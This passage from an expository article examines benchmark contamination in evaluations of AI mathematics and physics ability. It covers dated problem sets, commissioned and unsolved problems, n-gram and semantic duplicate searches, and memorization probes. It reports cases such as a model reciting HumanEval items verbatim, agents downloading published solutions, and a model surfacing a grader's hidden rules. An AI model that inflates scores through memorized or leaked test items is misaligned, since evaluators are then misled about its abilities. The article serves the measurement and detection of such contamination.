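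An open gap is somewhat protected from contamination even if the model has trained on the repository, because the repository contains the question but not the answer. But the answer may be public elsewhere. One task, from a teaching project, is to prove a step in the proof of the intermediate value theorem, which appears in introductory analysis textbooks. In a separate trial of Lean's built-in tactics, `exact?` filled many gaps that no other tactic could, mostly in teaching projects where a single mathlib lemma was enough.

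The 1,000 tasks also include 20 from a Lean copy of miniF2F, whose competition problems were public years before the snapshot. These got in because Letson and colleagues sampled for a variety of projects. They cycled through the repositories, taking the newest remaining gap from each on every pass, so a repository full of old problems could contribute as many tasks as an active research project. When the same goal appeared several times, they kept the most recent copy, which makes sense for collecting working code, but dating a problem requires the earliest one.

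Letson and colleagues report better results on teaching and benchmark repositories than on research formalizations, and they note that recent models may have trained on the benchmark problems. To limit contamination, a tester could use only the 562 tasks from formalization projects. Each task also has a date that testers can compare with a model's cutoff, but it is the "blame" date, which has the weakness described above.

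The highest achievable score is also unclear, because some of the unfinished statements may be false or impossible to prove as written, and nobody has checked how many. The 30.3% is therefore more useful for comparing provers than for estimating how much of the work they could take over.

Cao and colleagues chose the 110 theorems in Live Lean Triathlon by searching for existing formal proofs and keeping theorems for which they found none, so the date that matters is the date of their search rather than a model's training cutoff. They also block web search and version-control commands during the test, because a model could otherwise find a proof published after the search.

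The planned additions of 20 theorems every six months will renew this benchmark slowly. After a year it would have 150 theorems, 110 of them at least a year old. A score on the whole set would then depend mostly on the older theorems, so reporting scores on the newest ones separately would help.

### Contest problems

Dating a problem is easiest when it comes from a mathematics or programming contest. The organizers keep the problems secret until the contest, so nobody has to reconstruct a date from a file's history. Rute's example in the Zulip discussion was MathArena, a project that tests language models on mathematics competitions immediately after the competitions end. Testing this quickly also removes the need to trust a stated cutoff, because a model released before the contest can't have been trained on the contest's own problem sheet and solutions.

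The model must not have web access during the test, because participants often post solutions within hours. The tester must also use a version of the model that the developer finalized before the contest.

A problem from a new contest may be nearly identical to one in an old book or forum, because the committee may not know about the older version and contests often reuse familiar types of problem. Even a problem from yesterday's contest therefore needs a search for older versions. A single match can greatly affect the score on a small test. The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems, so one memorized solution could be worth a sixth of the marks.

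### When a dated set expires

A dated problem set is clean only for models older than its problems. RLM25 was new to the models that Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues tested, though the margin for GPT-4o was narrow. *RLMEval* (Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak, 2025) reused RLM25's six projects to test models on proving 613 theorems. Of the five models tested, only Llemma was certainly older than every project.

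The best of the newer models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, proved 10.3% of the theorems when given an informal proof and 128 attempts at each. Poiroux and colleagues acknowledge that the newer models may have trained on the projects, but say this would have raised the scores, which were low anyway. That reasoning supports their conclusion that these provers struggled with research mathematics, but a high score would have been hard to interpret because it could have come from training on the projects.

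In July 2026, *LeanFlow* (2026) evaluated an autoformalization system on RLM25's 145 statements from the PFR project, which had begun two years and eight months earlier. The system has to write a Lean statement and then prove it. The project's public repository may contain both the reference statement and a proof, so the project's start date is no reason to think that a model trained in 2025 or 2026 hasn't seen either one.

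Expiry also affects tests outside mathematics. Suppose models are tested on inventing a training method as good as one that researchers have just published. A model with a cutoff before the publication has to produce a new idea, but a model trained later may have seen the method in its training data, so it could score higher without being more inventive.

Such a test depends on a single answer, so it stops measuring invention once a model learns that answer. A benchmark with items from many months goes out of date more gradually, because a tester can keep using the items newer than the model's training data.

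Scores from before the expiry remain valid. If the RLM25 projects were not in GPT-4o's training data when Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues tested it, its 24.6% is still uncontaminated, even if later models have trained on those projects. But that score isn't comparable with a newer model's score on the same items. A fair comparison needs items newer than both models, so the older model has to be run again while it is still available.

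Several of these benchmarks are therefore meant to be renewed. The second version of miniCTX uses theorems from after November 2024. Poiroux and colleagues plan a new version of RLMEval every year, and Letson and colleagues plan a new snapshot of SorryDB every six months.

Renewing a benchmark makes its scores harder to compare over time. Letson and colleagues expect the gaps in SorryDB to become more difficult, because mathematicians will use better provers to fill the easy ones. A prover could then improve and still score lower on the next snapshot. Letson and colleagues propose chess-style Elo ratings, which rank provers by how they do against each other on shared tasks. These ratings can place provers tested on different snapshots on the same scale, but only if some older provers are also run on the new tasks.

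## Writing new problems or using unsolved ones

The answer to a recent problem stays out of training data only until developers train newer models. Benchmark authors can get longer protection by commissioning new problems and keeping the solutions unpublished, or by using problems that nobody has solved. Either choice makes it harder to tell whether a model's answer is right, because few people will have checked the unpublished solutions, and an unsolved problem has no known solution to compare with.

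### FrontierMath's commissioned problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI began collecting the problems after it hired Elliot Glazer, a recent mathematics PhD, in September 2024, according to Scientific American. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, expert mathematicians write and vet the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours to solve. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

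To finish Tier 4, Epoch AI invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day retreat in 2025 and offered to pay for their travel. It expected each to bring a problem that tests a technique from their own research, and to discuss its design with colleagues in neighboring fields. A problem written this way is unlikely to be on any web page. But the technique may well be in the mathematician's published papers, so a model can learn it in pretraining even if the problem isn't in the data.

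A program grades the answers. The model submits a short Python function that takes no input and returns the answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression. The format rules out problems that ask for a proof, and it works only if the answer is hard to guess.

Scores have risen quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a score of 2% at the start of 2025, or 24% after OpenAI's o3, and 40.7% at the end of the year. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives a best score of 94% by September 2026.

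A score of 94% means that the problems are no longer hard for the best models. It doesn't by itself show that the answers leaked, because a model that had become good enough at mathematics would score the same. Leakage is still possible, since OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Evaluators could look for leakage by comparing an OpenAI model's scores on that subset and on the remaining problems, and checking whether other companies' models show the same difference.

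One incident suggests that models work out at least some of the answers. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch AI fixed an error in the statement of a public problem. Several models had been answering 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the problem as originally written. A model recalling the intended answer would presumably have given a different number.

### Unpublished calculations in physics

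Models do just as well on another set of unpublished problems. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts in theoretical physics for problems from current research. Each problem needed a known solution that was easy to check, hard to guess, and impossible to look up. They collected 50 problems and asked the contributors not to publish their solutions in the near future.

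Some contributors used calculations from their notes that they had never published. More often, they changed the parameters of a problem from one of their recent papers. For example, one problem concerns a four-dimensional spacetime and its Page time, a quantity from the study of black holes and information. A published paper gives the calculation for a similar case in five dimensions. Adapting it means changing the equations and solving them numerically, which took one of the paper's authors about a day.

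Two of the agents tested on this problem, based on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the published five-dimensional formulas and got the wrong answer. Copying the published solution fails after this change of parameters, so the change is better than replacing 312 with 260 in the Sylow exercise, where the old argument still works.

Many of the original answers were formulas, which can be written in several equivalent ways. To avoid comparing formulas, Chandra and colleagues added numerical values to the questions, including values for irrelevant quantities, and graded the numerical answers. This also made the answers harder to guess.

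They ran each agent once with web search and once without it. The table shows how many of the 50 problems each one solved.

| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature, yet removing web search made little difference. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized large parts of that literature. The answers were new, but much of the material needed to reach them was in the training data. As Chandra and colleagues intended, TheoPhysEval therefore tests whether a model can adapt known methods accurately, not whether it can invent new ones.

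The answers may also have leaked. Some contributors used AI tools to help solve their own problems, so an AI company may have received both a problem and its solution before the test began.

### Few people have checked an unpublished answer

Chandra and colleagues at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several more problems. They rechecked these with the experts and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the corrections, all of Astra's answers to those problems were right. Without the recheck, the benchmark would have understated Astra's ability. But researchers who recheck only disagreements will miss any mistake that an expert and a model both make.

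FrontierMath had far more errors. According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The set now has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4.

An earlier article (October 2025), listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, reported that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once and estimated that less than 70% were within reach. Given the errors in the answer key, some of the problems that seemed out of reach may have had wrong answers.

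The corrections also give more evidence about leakage. If the 94% that Todd reports is for the corrected set, the model can't simply have memorized the original answers, because 40% of the problems in that set were corrected. This evidence is weak, since a correction may have changed a problem's wording but not its answer.

### Open conjectures that Lean can judge

An unsolved problem has no answer key, which rules out errors in the key but leaves nothing to grade a model's answer against. Formal Conjectures, a public collection that Google DeepMind maintains, handles this by requiring proofs in Lean. The collection has 7,559 Lean statements, of which 1,642 are open research conjectures (*Formal Conjectures*, Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026). Others are solved problems, or simple facts that test whether the definitions behave as they should. The conjectures come from sources such as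 research papers, Wikipedia, the Kourovka Notebook of unsolved problems in group theory, and the problems of Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician famous for posing them.

Each open statement has `sorry` in place of a proof. A model has to supply the proof, and Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step, accepts or rejects it. If the question asks for a value, such as the smallest number with some property, the model has to supply the value and prove it correct.

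*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses the same method for a smaller, harder benchmark. Bloom runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems. He picked the 68 conjectures that seemed most difficult and interesting from the 652 problems that were still open. A model can succeed by proving a conjecture or its negation.

One of these conjectures, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which no two subsets have the same sum. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, however small a fraction ε we choose, some of these sets have no number larger than ε · 2ⁿ. Lean could check the proof, so nobody had to know the answer beforehand.

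That proof cost $405, so it didn't count toward Astra's official score, which was based on one attempt per conjecture at up to $300 each. Within those limits, Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models resolved none. Further attempts with various budgets and settings brought Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

Firsching and colleagues inspect any proof of an open statement by hand, because it may settle a mistranslated statement instead of the real conjecture. They also audited a sample of 100 statements from outside the open group and found that at least 14 did not match their sources. Seven differed slightly in meaning, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended and might be too easy.

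Careful human review doesn't catch all such errors. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 recent papers and reviewed them by hand. A later audit by AI models revealed mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, it found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

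Some benchmarks of open problems use a checking program instead of Lean. Each problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* has its own program that tests whether a proposed solution works. One problem is to find a particular kind of curve, which is hard to find but possible to check. Most open problems require a general proof and don't fit this format. Adamczewski and Bloom add that the programs are error-prone and that Epoch AI estimates 10–40% of the benchmark's problems are unsolvable, because the required object may not exist.

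### Open questions in ordinary language

Many unsolved questions can't be stated in Lean. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) began with about three million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites, on subjects from mathematics to history and science fiction. They kept the 33,916 that had gone at least two years without any answer despite many views and votes.

Next, GPT-4o tried to answer each question, and another model judged both the question and the attempt. Nie and colleagues dropped questions that were vague or subjective, and those that GPT-4o had a good chance of answering correctly. That last filter probably also removed some questions whose answers GPT-4o had memorized, though it gives little evidence about what other models have memorized. Human reviewers then chose 500 of the remaining 7,685.

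Since these questions have no reference answers, Nie and colleagues use language models to screen out wrong answers before human experts review the rest. The models check the facts and logic and repeat their judgments, and a stricter version of the screen requires them all to agree. The best model's answers passed the screen on 15% of the questions, and experts confirmed that some of these were correct. Wrong answers can also pass, so the pass rate does not measure how many answers are correct.

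Nie and colleagues based this approach on an experiment with difficult exam questions that have known answers. They found that models were better at judging answers than at producing them, and that this advantage grew as models improved. The screen may still be less reliable on unsolved questions, where its error rate is hard to measure.

*OpenProblemBench* (2026) also uses models as judges for its 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. Four evaluator models assess whether each proposed solution solves the problem or makes trivial, nontrivial or breakthrough progress. Unlike Lean, this method can give credit for useful partial results. But a flawed proof could count as a solution if the evaluators miss the error.

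Human experts are more trustworthy judges, but using them takes much more work. Adamczewski and Bloom recount that 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions for the second batch of First Proof problems, with two or three referees per submission. The organizers would have to repeat this review for every new system.

### "Open" problems with published solutions

Nie and colleagues acknowledge that a question with no answer on Stack Exchange may have been answered elsewhere. Lists that specialists maintain can also miss existing solutions. At the end of October 2025, Bloom's website listed 685 of its 1,105 Erdős problems as open. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke used GPT-5 to search for earlier work and found published solutions to 10 problems that the site had not marked as solved, as well as notable partial progress on another 10.

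Erdős posed his problems in many places, and the solutions are often just as scattered. Sawhney and Sellke explain that "open" on this list of Erdős problems roughly meant that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and not found one.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a larger search in which an AI system went through 700 conjectures marked "Open" on Bloom's site and human experts evaluated the results. The experts counted 13 conjectures as addressed. Five of the solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight were already in the literature.

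Only eight of the 700 problems, about 1%, turned out to have known solutions, but those eight make up more than half of the 13 successes. Problems that someone has already solved are easier for a model, whether it remembers the solution, finds it by searching, or works it out again. A few problems wrongly labeled as unsolved can therefore account for much of a benchmark score.

In Formal Conjectures, 17 of a fixed set of 100 open statements have since moved to the solved category, three of them because someone noticed an existing solution. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) gathered 12,151 records of research problems, about half of them labeled open, and they warn that the label only reflects what each source claimed. When they reviewed an early 90-item version of their benchmark, they found that four of its open problems had been solved in 2026.

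"Unsolved" therefore means only that the people who keep the list don't know of a solution. A model may have trained on a forgotten paper that contains one. An author can lower this risk by searching the literature before choosing a problem, and again whenever a model solves it. Choosing famous problems also helps. Most of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős have received much attention in recent decades, so an existing solution would probably be well known. By contrast, Bloom notes that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to known techniques.

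Even a truly open problem may have years of partial results, and a model may have been trained on all of them. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a famous problem can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Such a solution would still be a discovery, but it wouldn't necessarily show that the model produced a significant new idea.

### What a private set protects

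Benchmark developers can also keep the problems themselves private, as Vals AI does with the 100 problems on its ProofBench leaderboard. This protects against direct overlap but not derivative overlap, which is still possible here because Ravi and colleagues took the underlying benchmark's problems from textbooks and qualifying exams.

Testing an AI company's model also exposes the problems to that company. Ravi and colleagues sent each problem to the developer's service, in both English and Lean. The model had up to 40 turns to search mathlib, run code and submit a proof. When a model succeeds, the developer's servers have handled a complete proof as well as the problem. Whether the company keeps or trains on this material depends on its policies, and the benchmark's author usually can't check.

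If a model's weights are available for download, the tester can run it without using the developer's servers. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath through another company, Fireworks, for data security. The service produced so many errors that Epoch AI used a random sample of only 100 problems from Tiers 1 to 3. This option isn't available for most leading models, because only their developers or approved partners can run them.

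Keeping problems private also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. Epoch AI has published 12 FrontierMath problems, so other mathematicians had little chance to spot the errors in the rest. With ProofBench, outsiders can't check whether a Lean statement is easier than the English one or search an open corpus for its source. Four systems have now scored 100% on ProofBench, so all 100 statements can be proved, but we still don't know whether each one has its intended meaning.

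### Cost, size, checking and life span

| Benchmark | Problems | Main cost | How it checks answers | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 338 | Mathematicians' time to write and review problems | Program compares them with a private key | Best score rose from 2% to 94% in under two years |
| TheoPhysEval | 50 | Up to about a day of an expert's time per typical solution | Program compares them with experts' answers | Best score was already 98% in the first test |
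| ProofBench | 100 | Lean experts' time to write and review statements | Lean checks the proof | Best score had reached 100% by October 2026 |
| Formal Conjectures | 1,642 open | Writing and correcting Lean statements | Lean checks the proof, and people check the statement | Until someone solves each problem |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | Up to $300 per conjecture for each model | Lean checks the proof | 17 solved by October 29, 2026 |
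| UQ | 500 | Expert review of each promising answer | Models screen, then people decide | Until someone answers each question |

Commissioned problems usually lose their value because models become good enough to solve them. A set of open problems shrinks as people and models solve them, but the remaining problems are as hard as before. According to Epoch AI, none of the models it had tested on FrontierMath Erdős by October 29 had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, which was before any of the 17 solutions existed. The 17 solved problems were therefore still safe to use for testing these models.

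Once an open problem has a published solution, a model with web access may just look it up. Yao and colleagues tested seven models on 40 problems solved in 2026. No model solved more than seven without web access, but the best solved 27 with it. In 167 of the 181 successful attempts with web access across all the models, the model had downloaded a page with the solution or a link to it.

AI companies also produce some of the solutions. For 55 of the 110 recently solved problems in the full OpenFrontiers benchmark, the published material credits an AI system with the key mathematics. A company's next model might learn from such a solution before the public sees it, so a training cutoff before the publication date doesn't guarantee that the model hasn't seen the solution. Yao and colleagues therefore also report a score for each model that excludes problems that its developer's systems solved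 or that had solutions before its cutoff. These exclusions left only 15 of the 40 problems for the OpenAI models.

Open problems protect best against memorized answers, but they are so hard that they barely separate today's models. Four of the five models in the official FrontierMath Erdős test scored zero. On TheoPhysEval's 50 easier problems, scores with web search ranged from 21 to 49, so these problems are much more useful for comparing the weaker models.

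## Checking chosen problems for overlap

Commissioned and unsolved problems are expensive, so most benchmark authors rely on cheaper filters, such as a library search or a date cutoff, and some overlapping items get through. If the developer has published the training corpus, authors can search it for these items. Otherwise, they have to test the model for signs that it has memorized them.

### Matching runs of words

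The usual corpus search flags an item if it shares at least one n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens, with the training text. According to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4.

A text of *m* words contains *m* − *n* + 1 runs of *n* words. "Show that every group of order 312 has a normal Sylow subgroup for some prime factor of its order" has 19 words, so it has seven runs of 13. The first run goes from "Show" to "for" and the last from "312" to "order". All seven contain "312", so a web page with the same exercise about a group of order 260 shares no run with it, even though the same short proof works. Changing "has" to "contains" also removes every match without altering the mathematics.

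The 50-character rule does better here. The text after the number is 62 characters long, so the rule still finds a match when only the number changes. But if the page also has "a prime" instead of "some prime", the rule finds no match.

Shorter runs catch more rewritten copies but also produce more false alarms. Yang, Chiang and colleagues give an example of two MMLU algebra questions that each ask whether two statements are true. One question is about Sylow subgroups and groups of order *p*², and the other is about groups of order 42. N-gram matching treats one as a copy of the other because both offer the options "True, True", "False, False" and so on.

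"Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples" measures how much a model can gain from text that n-gram matching misses. The paper used a language model to reword test items until the matching no longer flagged them, then trained models with 13 billion parameters on the reworded items and tested them on the originals.

| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after training on reworded items |
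|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | Llama 2 | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| HumanEval, programming | CodeLlama | 36.0 | 81.1 |

Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU raised Llama 2's MMLU score to 80.9, even though the translation shares almost no text with the English version. This is a worst case, because the model went through the translated test 16 times. It shows how much n-gram matching can miss, but not how much an accidental leak typically raises a score.

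A looser search can find some of what exact matching misses. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a tool that searches trillion-token corpora for phrases with similar words as well as identical ones. The paper lists 36 benchmark problems that only the looser search flagged, and manual checks confirmed that several had a counterpart with the same meaning in the corpus.

### Searching for the same task in other words

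Yang, Chiang and colleagues proposed a two-step search. A program first finds the training texts closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model then judges whether any of them is the same problem. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to Olmo 3's training data in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched about 260 GB of text, consisting of a random 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from later training stages.

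They looked for semantic duplicates, which they define as training examples that teach a model enough to solve the test item. A duplicate can be the same task reworded or a more general task that includes it. An exercise about groups of order 260 would probably count as a duplicate of the one about order 312.

The first step used embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, to find training data similar to each problem in two programming benchmarks, MBPP and CodeForces. Gemini 3 Flash then judged 100 close matches per problem from each of five training datasets, and Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs Flash flagged.

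Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. Checking only the closest match to each problem would have found duplicates for just 28.4% of the CodeForces problems.

They also ran published decontamination methods on the duplicate pairs they had found:

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 13-gram overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
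| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Spiesberger and colleagues call their duplicate rates lower bounds because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and the first judge missed up to 30% of some kinds of duplicates. But the first judge also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates among pairs the researchers had labeled by hand. At that rate, it would flag at least one of 100 unrelated matches for almost every problem, so the duplicate rates depend heavily on how well the second judge removed these mistakes.

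The 100% for MBPP is also less worrying than it seems. One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will include code that does this. A model that learned to do it from ordinary code has arguably learned what the benchmark is meant to test.

The search also found plain copies. The data for one of Olmo 3's later training stages contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

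To measure how semantic duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, because they had found no duplicates of it in the Olmo data. They wrote four semantic duplicates for each of 125 MuSR problems and put these 500 texts into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. Four duplicates of a problem per 10,000 examples was their estimate of the natural rate for MBPP. They compared the resulting models with ones fine-tuned on clean data.

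| Model | Gain on the 125 problems with duplicates | Gain on 125 other MuSR problems |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

For Olmo, part of the gain on the other problems comes from the clean model getting worse during fine-tuning. The second column still matters to benchmark authors, because deleting the items with known duplicates may not fully correct a score if the model has also improved on the remaining items. In a separate experiment, training on texts that were merely similar to MuSR problems barely changed the score, so a shared topic alone doesn't explain the gains.

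Some pretraining pipelines favor text that resembles benchmark questions. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) ranked a sample of web documents by their similarity to the training questions of nine benchmarks, including MMLU. They trained a fast classifier to recognize the top tenth and used it to help choose pages for the corpus. They didn't use test questions, but these usually resemble the training questions, so the selection probably brings in more near-duplicates of both.

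### Completing an item from memory

An author who can't access the corpus can show a model the beginning of an item and check whether the model continues with the original text. Alex Meiburg tried this on one ProofNet record and couldn't tell whether the model had memorized the text or guessed it. The evidence is stronger when a test uses hundreds of items and hides more of each one.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested whether models could complete problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, when shown only the beginning. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them. Given the first 40%, it did so for 39.2%. It also answered 63.8% of the problems correctly when given only the first 80% of the question. A model could guess the end of some problems, but it seems unlikely to guess the exact wording of so many from less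 than half the text.

The test works less well on short items with standard wording. The first 60% of the order-312 exercise ends at about "has a normal Sylow", and anyone who knows the subject could guess most of the rest.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a stricter test in which the model sees no part of the items it has to reproduce. The researchers gave a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer choices, and the reference answer.

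| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | Hy3-preview | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 73.8% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| GPQA | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In one case, ERNIE continued with the next four HumanEval problems in their original order and reproduced a typo, "examble". This is hard to explain unless ERNIE was trained on the test file.

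Even this test can give false alarms. For all four models, it flagged 12–15% of WinoGrande as leaked, because the benchmark is built from pairs of nearly identical sentences and a model that has seen one sentence in a pair can produce the other.

The researchers also recalculated each score with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell only from 77.95 to 76.48.

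This adjustment probably exaggerates the benefit of leakage, because ERNIE might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. Its GSM8K score fell from 91.21% to 17.21%, but only 19.9% of the questions could still earn credit. ERNIE therefore solved about 86% of the questions it had not recited, compared with about 92% of those it had. Either it is good at such questions, or it also trained on the ones it didn't recite.

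### Guessing what the question leaves out

An option-guessing test hides one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. Someone who knows the subject can work out the right answer, but usually not the exact wrong answers the author chose.

In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues used this test to check FLAME, their system for generating benchmark questions from textbooks. They kept only questions with short or numerical options, so that an exact match would be meaningful. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each question with the options that came before the hidden one. All three models correctly guessed far fewer hidden options in the FLAME questions than in three older benchmarks.

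The models still guessed some of the new options. Islam and colleagues suspect that these questions contain patterns. For example, if the first two options are 10 and 20, a model could sensibly guess 30 for the third. The success rate on new questions is therefore a better baseline than zero, but it is fair only if the new options are as hard to guess as the old ones. They may not be, because a different writer may choose less predictable wrong answers.

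Reddy and Karmakar ran a similar test on their 513 MMLU questions. Five of the six models reproduced between 13.1% and 21.4% of the hidden options exactly, and the sixth, DeepSeek-R1, reproduced none. Their headline result, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorization, is much weaker evidence because it also counts answers that share half their words with the hidden option, and cases where the model filled in one missing word of the question, which is often easy from context.

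They explain R1's result as a special kind of memory, because 76.6% of its answers matched partially and none matched exactly. A simpler explanation is that the scoring program misread R1's answers. In another of their experiments, R1 got only 29.2% of the original MMLU questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while Qwen3-235B got 83.3%.

Proof problems have no answer options to hide, but an author could hide a detail of the problem instead. For example, the author could replace the number in an exercise about groups of order 312 with a blank. Many other numbers would also make the statement true, so a model that repeatedly fills in 312 has probably seen the exercise.

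For agents, the hidden detail can be a rule that only the grading program contains. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task of writing four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the task's instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, which aren't in the task. Across 66 tasks, an automatic judge found possible hidden rules in the model's lists for 34, compared with 6 for the earlier Kimi K3. The music example alone is not strong evidence of overlap, because the model could have learned standard vocal ranges from harmony textbooks. General knowledge is a less likely explanation for the large difference between the two versions.

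### Comparing scores with a matched set

A model that benefits from overlap should do better on the exposed items than on new items of the same difficulty. If it solves a share *a* of *n* exposed items and a share *b* of *m* new ones, the gap is

G = a − b

and its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is

SE(G) = √[a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m].

As *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains, a gap larger than 1.96 standard errors is statistically significant by the usual standard. Suppose a model solves 80% of 100 old items and 75% of 100 new ones. The standard error of the gap is 5.9 points, so the 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,300 old items and 1,200 new ones, the standard error would be about 1.7 points, and the same gap would be significant.

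If each new item is an altered version of an old one, the author can work with the difference dᵢ between the model's scores on the two versions of item *i*. The standard error is then

SE(G) = √[Σ(dᵢ − G)² / (n(n − 1))].

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired formula wherever possible because it is usually more precise. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 original items and 62 of the altered ones, with 12 solved only in the original form and 4 only in the altered form. The paired standard error is 3.9 points, so the 8-point gap is barely significant. If we treated the two sets as unrelated, the standard error would be 6.7 points and the gap would not be significant.

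Both formulas assume that the items are independent. If several exercises in a benchmark depend on the same argument, a model will tend to solve all or none of them, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formulas give. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) corrects for this by adding a term for the correlation between scores within each group of related exercises.

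### GSM8K and its replica

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied this comparison to GSM8K. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. They matched the new problems to the old ones by the number of steps in the solution and the size of the answer, then checked the match in three ways:

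- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, when chance is 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved 4.07 GSM8K problems on average and 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained only on text from before GSM8K's release, did about equally well on both sets.

The last check is the most useful for other authors, because a model whose training data predates the old set can't have learned from it. But these two models are weak, so their results provide little evidence of whether the harder problems match.

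Some newer models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which supports memorization as a cause, though the relationship was moderate (squared rank correlation of 0.36). Models with large drops could still do arithmetic. For example, Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of the new problems.

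Later work has been more cautious about the cause of the gaps. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, accepts that they raise a concern about exposure but notes that the study doesn't rule out other explanations. The newest follow-up, *Excess Separability* (2026), gives several, including that GSM1k may be harder in some way that nobody controlled for, or that models may have adapted to GSM8K's style of wording without memorizing its problems.

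The follow-up proposes to check the match by testing whether a program can distinguish the two sets using only surface features. If the program is right only about half the time, the sets are well matched on those features. The follow-up also plans to include an OLMo model, so researchers can compare the verdict with a search of OLMo's public corpus.

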